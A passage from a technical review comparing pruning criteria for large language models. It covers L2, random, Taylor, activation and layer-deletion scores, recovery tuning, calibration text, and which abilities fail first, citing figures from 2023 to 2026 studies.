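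Perplexity still differed between the criteria at this depth, at 112 after element-wise Taylor pruning, 3,888 after random pruning and 39,266 after L2 pruning. The L2 figure is worse than the 32,000 that uniform guessing among all tokens would give. LLaMA-7B's perplexity rose sharply at a pruning ratio of about 20% under L2, and reached the same level under Taylor only at about 60%. On Vicuna-7B, removing 10% with L2 did as much damage as removing 60% with Taylor.

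### What recovery tuning does to the ranking

Recovery tuning raised the accuracy of the Taylor-pruned LLaMA-7B from 56.69% to 59.23% at the 20% cut. The second-order version reached 60.07%, which is the basis for the paper's claim that the method maintains 94.97% of the original accuracy. Counting only accuracy above random guessing, it keeps 88%. At the 50% cut, tuning raised the first-order version's accuracy to 48.69% and lowered its perplexity from 112 to 38, leaving it with about half of the unpruned model's lead over guessing.

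In 2023, a heavily pruned model could outperform an unpruned one of the same size. Ma and colleagues cut LLaMA-7B to 3.6 billion parameters, tuned it on Alpaca and compared it with StableLM-3B, a model of the same size trained from scratch and tuned on the same data. The pruned model's average accuracy was 50.30%, compared with 45.84% for StableLM-3B.

LLM-Pruner reports L2, random and Taylor results both before and after tuning only for LLaMA-13B. Tuning raised L2 by 11.0 points, random by 2.7 and Taylor by 2.2. This moved L2 from last place, 10.7 points behind Taylor, to second, 1.9 points behind.

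L2's recovery is less clear in perplexity than in accuracy. After tuning, L2 still had the worst perplexity, at 20.97, compared with 16.84 for random and 15.18 for Taylor. More than half of L2's lead over random pruning in mean accuracy comes from BoolQ, where the L2 model scored 73.24% and the unpruned model scored 68.47%. Recovery alone cannot lift a pruned model above the original, so some of the gain probably came from new things the model learned from Alpaca's instructions and answers.

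Mean accuracy can hide changes on individual benchmarks. When Ma and colleagues tuned the Taylor-pruned LLaMA-7B on 2.59 million examples instead of 50,000, its mean accuracy rose to 62.36%, less than a point below the original model's. It beat the original by 3.4 points on BoolQ and 3.2 on ARC-easy, but scored 6.4 points lower on HellaSwag, where it also did worse than after the shorter tuning.

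The results before tuning overstate the advantage of Taylor pruning for a thief who plans to tune the model. On LLaMA-13B, such a thief would have lost 1.9 points by using L2 instead of Taylor, and L2 needs neither gradients nor calibration text. It is unknown whether the 7B model, where L2 did much more damage, would recover as well.

### Why did L2 pruning collapse?

Ma and colleagues don't test why L2 does worse than random pruning. Other researchers' results bear on the question, mostly from different models, and several causes may contribute.

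The damage may come mainly from the neurons. LLM-Pruner's tests cut heads and neurons together, so we can't tell from them which cuts did the harm. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned the two separately in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and measured perplexity on short children's stories. Removing 30% of the heads raised perplexity from 11.54 to 23 under L2 and to 140 under random pruning. For neurons, L2 was somewhat better than random at 30% and 50% but far worse at 70%, with a perplexity of 18,934 against 1,126.

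Judging by those numbers, weight size seems to be a better guide for pruning heads than for pruning neurons. In *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) also found that a score based on weight size could beat a gradient score for heads on some models but not others. The GPT-2 comparison is weak, though, because Faumi and Sumanathilaka ranked L2 scores across the whole model but drew random groups separately in each layer, so L2 could concentrate its cuts in a few layers and random pruning could not. They also attribute the damage to the loss of the largest neurons, although they describe the method as removing the smallest.

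Gated layers, which LLaMA has and GPT-2 doesn't, may make the problem worse because they divide a neuron's strength arbitrarily between its matrices, which makes its L2 score partly arbitrary. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) reports a similar collapse on Llama-3.2, which also has gated layers. Removing 10% of the neurons by L2 caused an extreme rise in perplexity on WikiText, while removing them by the distance between each neuron's largest and smallest weights raised it by 54%. The weights alone therefore contain some usable information about which neurons matter, and L2 misses it. The arbitrary division of strength is a plausible reason, but the experiment did not test it.

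A few months before LLM-Pruner appeared, Santacroce, Shen and colleagues (2023) found in *What Matters In The Structured Pruning of Generative Language Models?* that L2 pruning performed worse than random pruning. They gradually removed neurons from small GPT models while fine-tuning them. With half of the neurons left in GPT-Neo-125m, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 20.8 under L2 and 18.9 under random pruning, compared with 16.1 for the full model.

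They also measured two properties of the surviving neurons. Sensitivity is the size of a neuron's output multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, which is close to a Taylor score. Uniqueness is how poorly other neurons can reproduce the neuron's output. L2 pruning left neurons that scored low on both, so it had removed useful neurons and kept redundant ones. These measurements show a correlation, and the largest model in the study had 1.3 billion parameters. Training the pruned model to imitate the full one narrowed the gap between the criteria, much as recovery tuning did on LLaMA-13B.

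The best-tested explanation is that magnitude pruning ignores the size of the inputs that the weights multiply. In large language models, a few entries in each token's list of numbers are about 100 times larger than the rest. A weight of 0.1 that multiplies an entry of 100 contributes 10 to the output, while a weight of 1 that multiplies an entry of 1 contributes 1. Magnitude pruning would delete the 0.1 weight, which changes the output ten times as much as deleting the other.

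*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a remedy called Wanda, which multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input. With half its weights set to zero, LLaMA-7B scored 54.21% on seven question sets under Wanda and 46.94% under plain magnitude pruning, compared with 59.99% for the intact model. Wanda also compares weights only with others that feed the same output, which may account for some of the gain. More importantly, this was unstructured pruning, and a group's total can behave differently from a single weight.

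In *Fluctuation-Based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues adapted Wanda to prune whole groups and compared it with LLM-Pruner on LLaMA-7B, using the same seven question sets. At 20% pruning without tuning, the adapted Wanda had an accuracy of 63.35%, marginally above the unpruned model and 6.7 points above element-wise Taylor pruning. Its perplexity was 22.12, slightly worse than Taylor's 19.09 but far below L2's 582. This fits the idea that L2 fails because it ignores the inputs, but the test is indirect because An and colleagues ran no L2 pruning under their own settings. At 50%, the adapted Wanda did worse than Taylor on both measures, with a perplexity of 366 and an accuracy of 37.83%.

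In the same experiments, An and colleagues also tested their own method, FLAP, which removes groups whose inputs vary little from text to text and adds back their average contribution as a constant. At the 20% setting, FLAP reached an accuracy of 62.08% and a perplexity of 14.62 without tuning or gradients, and it left a slightly smaller model than LLM-Pruner. Taylor pruning did the least damage of the criteria that Ma and colleagues compared on LLaMA-7B, but other methods soon did less damage to the same model.

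## Comparisons of the criteria on newer models, 2025 and 2026

In most tests on models newer than those Ma and colleagues pruned, a gradient score beats weight magnitude. Taylor pruning does less well against scores that use activations, and on some recent models it has lost even to magnitude.

### Weight size against gradients at a 50% cut

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues compared three criteria within a single pruning procedure, so that only the scores differed. The criteria were weight magnitude, the square of gradient times weight, and the same product with the gradient estimated from a small adapter. The study pruned BERT-base, LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B by 50%. BERT-base is a small text-classification model that Google released in 2018. Only Mistral-7B, from September 2023, is newer than the models in the LLM-Pruner tests.

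| Model and measure | Unpruned | Magnitude | Full gradients | Adapter gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, mean of eight language tasks | 82.97 | 80.72 | 81.87 | 82.14 |
| LLaMA-7B, mean accuracy (%) | 66.09 | 52.79 | 56.28 | 56.57 |
| LLaMA-7B, perplexity on WikiText2 | 12.63 | 32.59 | 30.45 | 28.46 |
| Mistral-7B, mean accuracy (%) | 71.60 | 56.49 | 64.05 | 64.19 |
| Mistral-7B, perplexity on WikiText2 | 5.25 | 26.64 | 18.12 | 15.36 |

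Pruning by adapter gradients kept 89.7% of Mistral-7B's original accuracy, while pruning by magnitude kept 78.9%. Guessing would score 35.7% on these seven question sets. Of the accuracy above that level, the two criteria kept 79% and 58% on Mistral-7B, and 69% and 56% on LLaMA-7B. Their results were similar at low pruning ratios and differed more at higher ones.

Liu and colleagues attribute the wider gap on Mistral-7B to its gated feed-forward blocks and to its attention design, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. LLaMA-7B has the same kind of gate, so of these two features only the shared keys and values could account for the difference, and they did not test whether they do. Their magnitude result for LLaMA-7B also needs some caution, because its BoolQ and PIQA scores match those the paper reports for LLM-Pruner to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error.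 The Mistral scores do not match in this way.

All these results come after tuning, because the procedure prunes in rounds and trains the adapter after each one. This repeated pruning and training seems to matter more than the criterion. At the same size, LLM-Pruner's one-step Taylor pruning reached 48.35% on LLaMA-7B, which is 7.9 points below the full-gradient version in the table, while magnitude pruning is 3.5 points below it.

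### How a small adapter replaces the full gradient

A LoRA adapter consists of two thin matrices, B and A, and a layer with frozen weight matrix W uses W + BA in its place. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 64, then B has 64 columns, A has 64 rows, and together they have 524,288 entries, 1/32 as many as W.

The Taylor score needs a gradient for every entry of W. Since the layer uses only the sum W + BA, a small change to an entry of BA affects the loss exactly as much as the same change to the matching entry of W. But BA is as large as W, so storing its gradient would save nothing. Liu and colleagues instead estimate that gradient from the change that one training step would make to BA. Let G_A and G_B be the gradients of A and B. A step of size 1 subtracts each gradient from its matrix, and BA then falls by:

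BA − (B − G_B)(A − G_A) = G_B A + B G_A − G_B G_A

The score multiplies each entry of this estimate by the matching entry of W + BA and squares the result:

importance of entry (i, j) = [(G_B A + B G_A − G_B G_A)ᵢⱼ × (W + BA)ᵢⱼ]²

The adapter method stores gradients only for A and B. On LLaMA-7B, it used 5.5 GB of peak graphics memory and took 16 minutes to prune, compared with 11.6 GB and 32 minutes for full gradients. Magnitude pruning needed the same memory and time as the adapter method. The absolute memory figures are hard to interpret, because the unpruned weights alone take about 12.9 GB, but the relative figures suggest that someone with modest hardware can compute a gradient score with roughly the same memory and time as a magnitude score.

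The estimate is fairly rough because an adapter of rank 64 captures only the part of the full gradient that lies along the directions its matrices cover. Liu and colleagues measured how well the two methods agree on the order of importance, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was about 0.72 at rank 32 and above 0.75 at rank 64, with attention layers above 0.85 and feed-forward layers lower. Yet the two methods produced equally good pruned models. Many groups near the cut-off may be interchangeable, or the tuning between rounds may hide the ranking mistakes.

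The procedure also deals with the noise in gradients from a small sample of text. It scores the groups on several batches and treats a group as less important if its rank varies a lot. (The formula in the paper averages signed deviations from the mean rank, which always come to zero, so the program presumably uses absolute or squared deviations.)

### Adding activations to the score

Kara laouar, Bouyahiaoui and Boutorh (2026), in *TriSP*, combine weight size, activation size and gradients. They score each channel that feeds into the last matrix of a block, where a neuron is one channel and a head is a run of 128 channels in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Writing a for the typical size of the channel's activation, w for the weights that multiply it and g for their gradients, the scores are:

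activation score = a × mean of |w|

gradient score = a × mean of |w| × |g|

TriSP score = √(activation score × gradient score)

The score takes the absolute value of the gradient separately for each of 512 calibration passages, so gradients of opposite sign don't cancel as they do in LLM-Pruner's first-order score. The square root keeps noisy gradients from dominating.

On Vicuna-7B without tuning, the activation score did about as well as the gradient score at 20% pruning and better at 30% and 40%. Its perplexity was 8.92, 11.26 and 16.12 at the three levels, against 8.91, 12.17 and 17.14 for the gradient score. Combining the two scores gave 8.81, 10.95 and 15.83, which is 1% to 3% lower than the better score alone. The test did not include plain Taylor pruning, since the gradient score here also contains the activation size.

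Kara laouar and colleagues then compared their method on LLaMA-2-7B with LLM-Pruner's Taylor score and with FLAP, which uses no gradients and scores groups by how much their inputs vary. The table gives mean accuracy on six question sets. Guessing would score 33.3%, and the unpruned model scores 63.79%.

| Method | 20% pruned | 20%, tuned | 50% pruned | 50%, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Pruner (Taylor) | 56.35 | 58.78 | 34.11 | 41.02 |
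| FLAP, without its added constant | 54.51 | n/a | 40.84 | n/a |
| FLAP, with its added constant | 56.34 | n/a | 42.48 | n/a |
| TriSP | 59.35 | 60.98 | 43.12 | 48.18 |

FLAP and Taylor tied at 20% pruning, although An and colleagues had found FLAP more than five points ahead on the original LLaMA-7B. At 50%, FLAP was clearly ahead, and the Taylor-pruned model was barely better than guessing.

Part of that gap at 50% comes from how the methods spread cuts across layers. TriSP and FLAP decide how much to cut from each layer, while LLM-Pruner takes the same share from every layer it prunes. When Kara laouar and colleagues made their method cut all layers equally, perplexity at 50% rose from 27.63 to 53.46. Up to 30% pruning, equal cuts changed perplexity by at most 0.34, so TriSP's three-point lead over Taylor at 20% probably comes from the score.

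The results on other models are mixed. On Mistral-7B at 20%, tuned Taylor pruning scored 60.01% and untuned FLAP scored 54.86%. On DeepSeek-7B, untuned FLAP scored 59.34%, about the same as tuned Taylor pruning at 59.02%.

*Train Large, Deploy Compact* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for gradients. It analyses a toy model with a single attention block and shows that the loss is less sensitive to pruning errors under a gradient method than under an activation method. Its experiments prune LoRA adapters, though, so they provide little evidence about which heads and neurons to remove from a full model.

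### Deleting whole layers

In *Layer as Puzzle Pieces*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested magnitude and Taylor scores for choosing which entire layers to delete from seven models, without tuning. They computed the L1 score and the element-wise Taylor score over each whole layer, with gradients from 128 WikiText2 samples. They always kept the first four layers and the last two.

They also tested the score from an earlier method, ShortGPT, which uses only activations. The score measures the angle between a layer's input and output vectors, and ShortGPT deletes the layers that change the direction least. The table shows mean accuracy on seven question sets, on which guessing would score 32.1%. MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, replaces BoolQ.

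| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude, 20% | Taylor, 20% | ShortGPT, 20% | Magnitude, 30% | Taylor, 30% | ShortGPT, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 62.11 | 40.44 | 52.47 | 52.64 | 37.52 | 47.33 | 46.21 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 65.58 | 39.65 | 59.26 | 60.49 | 35.12 | 54.55 | 53.07 |
| Vicuna-7B | 61.91 | 40.88 | 53.45 | 53.91 | 38.12 | 45.20 | 47.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.17 | 36.59 | 49.74 | 56.49 | 35.09 | 40.26 | 37.72 |
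| LLaMA-3-8B | 67.75 | 41.32 | 42.18 | 57.24 | 35.87 | 39.53 | 41.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.78 | 44.65 | 46.11 | 50.21 | 40.11 | 36.85 | 44.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.39 | 48.88 | 42.34 | 46.79 | 41.52 | 35.93 | 41.80 |

When results from a milder cut of about 10% are included, Taylor beat magnitude in 18 of 21 comparisons, and ShortGPT beat Taylor in 17 of 21. Taylor's lead over magnitude was large on the LLaMA-2 models. At the 20% cut, it was less than a point on LLaMA-3-8B, and magnitude led by 6.5 points on Qwen3-4B.

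Even Taylor's small lead on LLaMA-3-8B is doubtful. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 9.45 on C4, a collection of web text. At the 20% cut, it rose to 43 under magnitude and 1,550 under Taylor, and at 30% it reached 242 under magnitude and 44,214 under Taylor. Taylor's accuracy lead at 30% comes almost entirely from MMLU, where it scored 47.06% against magnitude's 24.19%. Over the other six question sets, Taylor averaged 38.3% and magnitude 37.8%.

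The position of the deleted layers may explain much of this. On LLaMA-3-8B, magnitude pruning removed layers between 4 and 14, while Taylor pruning removed layers between 18 and 29. The pattern on LLaMA-2-7B was similar, so comparing the two criteria on these models partly meant comparing the removal of early and late layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the first layers that Taylor pruning removed were 4 and 5, and its advantage disappeared at the 30% cut.

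Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, also found that Taylor did worse on LLaMA-3-8B than a similarity score like ShortGPT's. They removed 25% of the model without tuning and recalculated the scores after each deletion. They calibrated on training questions from eight benchmarks and tested on the same benchmarks' test questions. Mean accuracy fell from 69.99% to 56.06% under Taylor and to 60.10% under the similarity score. On MMLU, the Taylor-pruned model scored 25.03%, which is what guessing would give.

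Their own method tries deleting each layer in turn and removes the one whose deletion lowers accuracy least. This applies the oracle criterion to layers, which are few enough to make it practical. It kept 65.04%. The result depends heavily on the calibration data. With C4, the method kept only 50.23%, less than Taylor. Pruning took 4.6 hours on average, compared with 10.4 hours for Taylor and 9 minutes for similarity.

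The similarity score can also badly underestimate a layer's importance. In OLMo, another open model, it rates layer 16 as unimportant, but deleting that layer lowers accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. Hinostroza and colleagues explain that a layer may make a small change that later layers amplify.

### Random selection and a rule with no score

The comparisons by Liu and colleagues, Kara laouar and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues have no random baseline, so they cannot show whether magnitude still does worse than random selection, as L2 did on LLaMA-7B in 2023. They also cannot show how much of Taylor's advantage over magnitude is due to poor selection by magnitude.

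Hinostroza and colleagues compared random deletion of layers, averaged over five draws, with their accuracy method and the similarity score, but not with Taylor or magnitude. They tuned each pruned model with LoRA for up to ten passes through the data. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the accuracy method scored 60.5 after a 25% cut and similarity scored 59.6, and they describe random deletion as competitive with both. At 50%, the accuracy method scored 42.2, similarity 31.2 and random deletion 20.5. At 75%, all three scored between 9 and 13. They picked the best pass for each model by its test score, which probably raises every method's results a little.

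Random selection seems good enough for light pruning that tuning will repair, but clearly worse for deep pruning. This evidence covers only the removal of whole layers. When the 2023 test on LLaMA-13B pruned 20% of the model by removing heads and neurons, random selection was still 4.2 points behind Taylor after tuning. These studies don't settle how random selection compares with Taylor on a model as recent as LLaMA-3.

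Deleting layers by a fixed rule can also compete with choosing them by score. In *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact*, Oh, Lee and Ryu (2026) deleted the last layers of six LLaMA and Qwen models, except the final one, and then tuned the models with ordinary LoRA. They measured the share of the original accuracy that remained, without subtracting chance accuracy. At both 25% and 50% pruning, this rule retained more accuracy than ShortGPT on every model except LLaMA-3-8B. However, ShortGPT ran with its own recovery procedure, so the comparison does not isolate the choice of layers.

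Oh and colleagues then changed only the tuning. Their method adds full-size trainable matrices to the layers next to the deleted ones, then multiplies them into the existing weights, so the final model is no larger. With the same layers deleted, LLaMA-3-8B kept 91.3% of its accuracy at the 25% cut, compared with 83.9% with LoRA. At the 50% cut, it kept 69.5%, compared with 63.0% with LoRA.

These are scores on questions with fixed answers. On three benchmarks where the model must write its answer, LLaMA-3-8B kept only 39.9% of its original performance after the 25% cut and LoRA tuning, and 50.0% with the stronger tuning.

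## Llama 3 under Taylor pruning: which abilities fail first

A pruned model can score well on questions with fixed answers and still be unable to do what a user asks. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of abilities on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta trained to follow users' requests. They used LLM-Pruner's first-order Taylor score and removed between 10% and 70% of the heads and neurons in each layer. They pruned every layer in a single step, although Ma and colleagues advise sparing the first and last layers, so more careful pruning might do less damage.

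### The order of failure

Salim and colleagues sorted their tests into three groups. For instruction-following, they used IFEval, which gives instructions that a program can check were followed (a minimum length, for example), and JSONSchemaBench, which asks for data in a set machine-readable format. Nine question sets, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, covered knowledge and reasoning. For language modelling, they measured perplexity on WikiText and C4 and used BLiMP, which tests whether the model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability.

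Llama 3 lost its ability to follow instructions first. At 30% pruning, its IFEval score had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41, and it had largely lost the ability to produce valid structured output. Accuracy on knowledge and reasoning fell roughly linearly and was still more than half its original level at 50% pruning. Language modelling declined last. The test didn't include magnitude or random pruning, so it can't show whether this order is specific to Taylor pruning. It also used only one random seed and one model family.

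In a second set of experiments in the same paper, which compares calibration texts on one Llama model, abilities fail in a different order. The paper's main models are the 8-billion-parameter model and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and it does not specify which of them these runs used. The table shows scores in percent after pruning, with no recovery. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that the model must solve in writing. "Knowledge" is the average for MMLU and ARC, where guessing would score about 25%.

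| Calibration text | Share pruned | GSM8K | Knowledge | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned) | 0% | 72.3 | 54.5 | 76.4 |
| Books | 10% | 18.7 | 50.5 | 70.2 |
| Books | 30% | 4.2 | 36.8 | 53.2 |
| Books | 50% | 1.5 | 28.3 | 28.1 |
| Maths problems | 10% | 70.8 | 51.1 | 70.9 |
| Maths problems | 30% | 50.6 | 39.9 | 54.6 |
| Maths problems | 50% | 19.6 | 29.5 | 30.9 |
| Both | 10% | 67.5 | 50.8 | 73.5 |
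| Both | 30% | 42.2 | 39.2 | 53.2 |
| Both | 50% | 10.5 | 29.2 | 30.5 |

After calibration on books, maths failed long before instruction-following. With 30% pruned, the model kept 6% of its original GSM8K score and 70% of its IFEval score. Knowledge also fell faster than instruction-following, with the model keeping only 40% of its lead over chance. With 50% pruned, it kept just over half of its raw knowledge accuracy, as in the first experiment, but that was only three points above chance.

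The two experiments aren't fully comparable. The IFEval figure in the table averages four ways of scoring, some of them lenient, and even a badly damaged model can satisfy a few simple rules by accident. Still, the claim that instruction-following fails first holds only for the three groups in the first experiment, which included no written maths. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions and one of the nine knowledge sets, may also overstate what the pruned model knows. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* found that TruthfulQA scores tended to rise as MMLU scores fell, and attributed this to the scoring method.

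That paper also found the opposite order. After its author removed 40% of the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, choosing them by the spread of their weights, IFEval rose from 10.4% to 15.2% while MMLU and GSM8K fell. The 3-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Both were base models, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions, so they had little of that ability to lose. The result doesn't contradict the collapse that Salim and colleagues saw in a model that could follow instructions.

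Language modelling does not always last longest either. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, fitted one formula to results from ten models and three pruning methods, none of them Taylor:

performance = original performance × P₀ × (1 − r)^α

Here r is the share pruned, α controls how fast performance falls, and P₀ corrects for a poor fit at small cuts. With the fitted values, a model pruned by 50% keeps 82% of its score on multiple-choice reasoning, 46% on language modelling and 27% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. The language modelling score is the inverse of the logarithm of perplexity, and the reasoning scores are not corrected for guessing. Scoring choices like these can change the order in which abilities appear to fail.

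### Why low perplexity can hide an unusable model

Salim and colleagues warn that perplexity is unreliable for pruned models because it measures the probability of single tokens and does not show whether the model's own output makes sense. Perplexity is calculated on a real text, so the model predicts each token from the correct preceding words, even if it would have written different ones. When the model answers a user, each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake affects everything after it.

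Perplexity is an average, so it can hide rare but serious errors. Suppose pruning lowers the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 0.05 at one position in twenty and changes nothing elsewhere. The average loss rises by ln(10) ÷ 20, or about 0.115, and perplexity rises by about 12%, for example from 10 to 11.2. But a 200-token answer contains about ten of these positions, and a single wrong digit or missing bracket can make the answer useless.

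Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage from pruning, because the model only has to rank the right option above a few others. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed eight attention blocks from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Average accuracy on five multiple-choice sets went from 69.3% to 69.8%, while the average on five tests with written answers fell from 22.3% to 13.2%. When they removed eight feed-forward blocks instead, the model averaged 64.3% on multiple choice and 0.8% on written answers, and it solved no GSM8K problems.

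He and colleagues trace this gap to the last step of the model's computation. Let h be the list of numbers that a layer produces and Δh the change that pruning causes. They compare the directions of the old and new lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions match:

1 − similarity ≈ ‖Δh⊥‖² ÷ (2‖h‖²)

Δh⊥ is the part of the change at right angles to h. If it is a tenth as long as h, similarity falls by only 0.005. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function exponentiates the scores to turn them into probabilities. Raising one token's score by 1 relative to another multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 2.7. He and colleagues swapped in one pruned layer at a time and found that the lists and scores stayed similar while the probabilities shifted considerably.

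This explanation works best when the model samples each token from its predicted probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token, and softmax can't change which one that is because it preserves the order of the scores. Two other causes that He and colleagues mention seem more important in that case. The right token competes with the whole vocabulary instead of three other options, and errors build up from one token to the next.

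### Incoherent answers and lost skills

A model can fail a maths problem by making a coherent mistake or by writing gibberish. Salim and colleagues separated the two with a simple program. It flags an answer as degenerate if a standard compression tool shrinks it to less than 30% of its original size, which indicates heavy repetition, or if one three-word sequence makes up more than half of the answer.

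The unpruned model gave degenerate answers to 0.3% of GSM8K problems, and this share rose to 27% at the 50% cut. It varied with the calibration text, from 10% after calibration on maths to 51% after calibration on books. On IFEval, the rate reached 50% to 70% with every calibration text. Salim and colleagues conclude that much of the loss in maths comes from a general inability to respond coherently, so that loss overstates the loss of reasoning.

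The reported figures limit this conclusion. Only 30% of the wrong GSM8K answers at the 50% cut were degenerate, so most were coherent enough to pass the filter. An answer can also be both repetitive and wrong. In one example, the unpruned model correctly calculated that a man was 32 years old, while the pruned model wrote a long sum that began with 30, repeatedly added 3, and gave the total as 9.

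Evidence from deleting whole layers suggests that pruning also destroys skills. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 200 short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer, so rambling could not affect the score. Removing a single layer near the middle of the model substantially lowered accuracy. The model's text remained largely fluent when the deleted layer was near those whose removal hurt maths most.

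They then tried to restore the skill by training layer-pruned models on GSM8K's training problems, with solutions written by the unpruned model. This setup favored recovery, since the training problems were the same kind as the test problems. The Llama model's score rose from 0.9% to at most 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the unpruned model. If pruning had only damaged the form of the answers, this training should have recovered more.

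Training after pruning can restore the form of a model's output without repairing other damage. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) pruned models that turn spoken-style requests into commands for household devices, then fine-tuned them on that task. At a 50% cut, the models retained the general pattern of a command better than its details. They lost more accuracy in choosing the device (24.2%) than the operation (21.1%), and more in setting the value (20.7%) than in naming the setting to change (14.5%).

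Some pruned models also refused requests they could have carried out. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, turned down 7.7% of feasible requests before pruning and 80.8% after a 50% cut with FLAP and fine-tuning. The pruned model also rejected 99.9% of impossible requests, so a test containing only those would have made it look excellent. The damage was small at a 10% cut, where seven of the eight combinations of model and method lost less than 0.6% accuracy. These experiments used activation and similarity scores to choose what to prune, so Taylor pruning might fail differently.

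### How calibration text shapes the result

In experiments by Salim and colleagues, maths performance depended heavily on the calibration text. After a 10% cut, the model solved 70.8% of GSM8K problems if the Taylor scores came from maths text and 18.7% if they came from books. After a 30% cut, it solved 50.6% and 4.2%, respectively. Knowledge and IFEval scores hardly depended on the text, though maths text was slightly better than books on both after the 30% cut.

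Novels contain few written calculations, so the heads and neurons that the model needs for arithmetic may look unimportant when the scores are computed on books. Salim and colleagues used 32 examples from each dataset, so changing the text takes little effort. A thief who wants to sell a particular ability could protect it by choosing suitable examples. However, the experiment covers only one subject, and the calibration problems have the same format as the test, which may account for part of the gain.

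Calibration text also affected abilities unevenly in a study of unstructured pruning. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, pruned Llama 3.1 8B with SparseGPT, a method that sets individual weights to zero and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. With 60% of the weights removed and web text (C4) used for calibration, the model kept 60.7% of its score on general language tasks and 0.4% of its score on writing code. When calibrated on equal parts general text, everyday reasoning, code and maths, it kept 59.7% of its general language score and 52.3% of its code score.

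The usual tests would not have revealed the difference. Accuracy on two sets of everyday reasoning and science questions varied by only 2.85 points across four calibration texts. The mixture's advantage over C4, averaged across the four abilities, was 4.6 points at 30% pruning and 18.8 at 60%. It was much smaller under Wanda, which does not adjust the remaining weights. In the structured experiment, calibrating on the wrong text already severely damaged maths ability at 10% pruning, but the different method and much smaller calibration sample make a direct comparison uncertain.

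Specialised calibration text is not always better. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) prunes sub-networks from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of them. The pruned model scored 38.9% on a maths test and 61.7% on MMLU after calibration on C4, compared with 40.8% and 58.5% after calibration on maths problems. This doesn't undermine the Llama result, because removing sub-networks is a different operation from removing heads and neurons, but it suggests that the value of matching the text to the task depends on what the method removes.

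### Small gains from recovery

Salim and colleagues used distillation to recover performance lost to pruning. The pruned model wrote its own continuations of prompts and learned to match the probabilities that a larger model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, gave to each token. They compared training on Alpaca's general instructions, GSM8K's maths problems and a mixture of the two.

Distillation on Alpaca raised the average score the most, but only by 1.0 point. The mixture raised it by 0.9 points and maths data by 0.5, which is too small a gain to distinguish from chance. Most of the improvement was in instruction-following. For example, after a 50% cut guided by maths text, Alpaca raised the IFEval score from 30.9% to 40.3%, while maths data raised it only to 32.1%. Distillation did not make up for a poor choice of calibration text. When the model was pruned by 10% with books as the calibration text,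 distillation on maths problems lowered its GSM8K score from 18.7% to 15.6%.

The gains may be small because the models received little training. Each run used 1.5 million tokens per dataset in batches of 256 examples, probably fewer than a hundred updates, at a low learning rate. Salim and colleagues list their limited token budget as a weakness. Ma and colleagues trained longer, and their recovery tuning raised accuracy by 2.5 points on LLaMA-7B pruned by 20%.

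Pruning before distillation beat the reverse order in 31 of 45 matched pairs, by an average of 0.9 points. Nearly all of that advantage came from runs that used mixed calibration text. Computing the Taylor score from the same loss used for recovery did not help, although Salim and colleagues had expected it to. Runs that used the same loss for both averaged 38.7%, and runs that used different losses averaged 39.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

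### How the rankings drift

The Taylor score ignores interactions between groups, so deleting some groups can make the scores of the others out of date. Salim and colleagues recomputed the scores on the pruned model and compared the old and new rankings of the surviving groups within each layer. The correlation, which would be 1 if the order had not changed, was 0.95 to 0.98 after a 10% cut and 0.69 to 0.77 after a 50% cut. A second score, based on squared gradients alone, showed the same pattern.

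The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked surviving groups mostly kept their positions, while those in between moved more. Some of this would happen in any noisy ranking, because a group at the top can only move down and groups with similar scores swap places easily. Salim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the drift could explain why pruning in several rounds, with new scores each time, preserves more than a single cut. The comparison also leaves out the deleted groups, so it can't show how many of them would have become important after the others were removed.

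### Demoted and erased answers

When a pruned model gives a wrong answer, it may have lost the right one or only made it less probable than another. *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (Hoang, Cho and colleagues, 2023) calls these possibilities "forgotten" and "displaced" knowledge. It favours displacement because adding a trained prompt to the input restored about as much accuracy as retraining with LoRA. But the average gain on pruned models was only 0.37 points, which leaves most of the loss unexplained.

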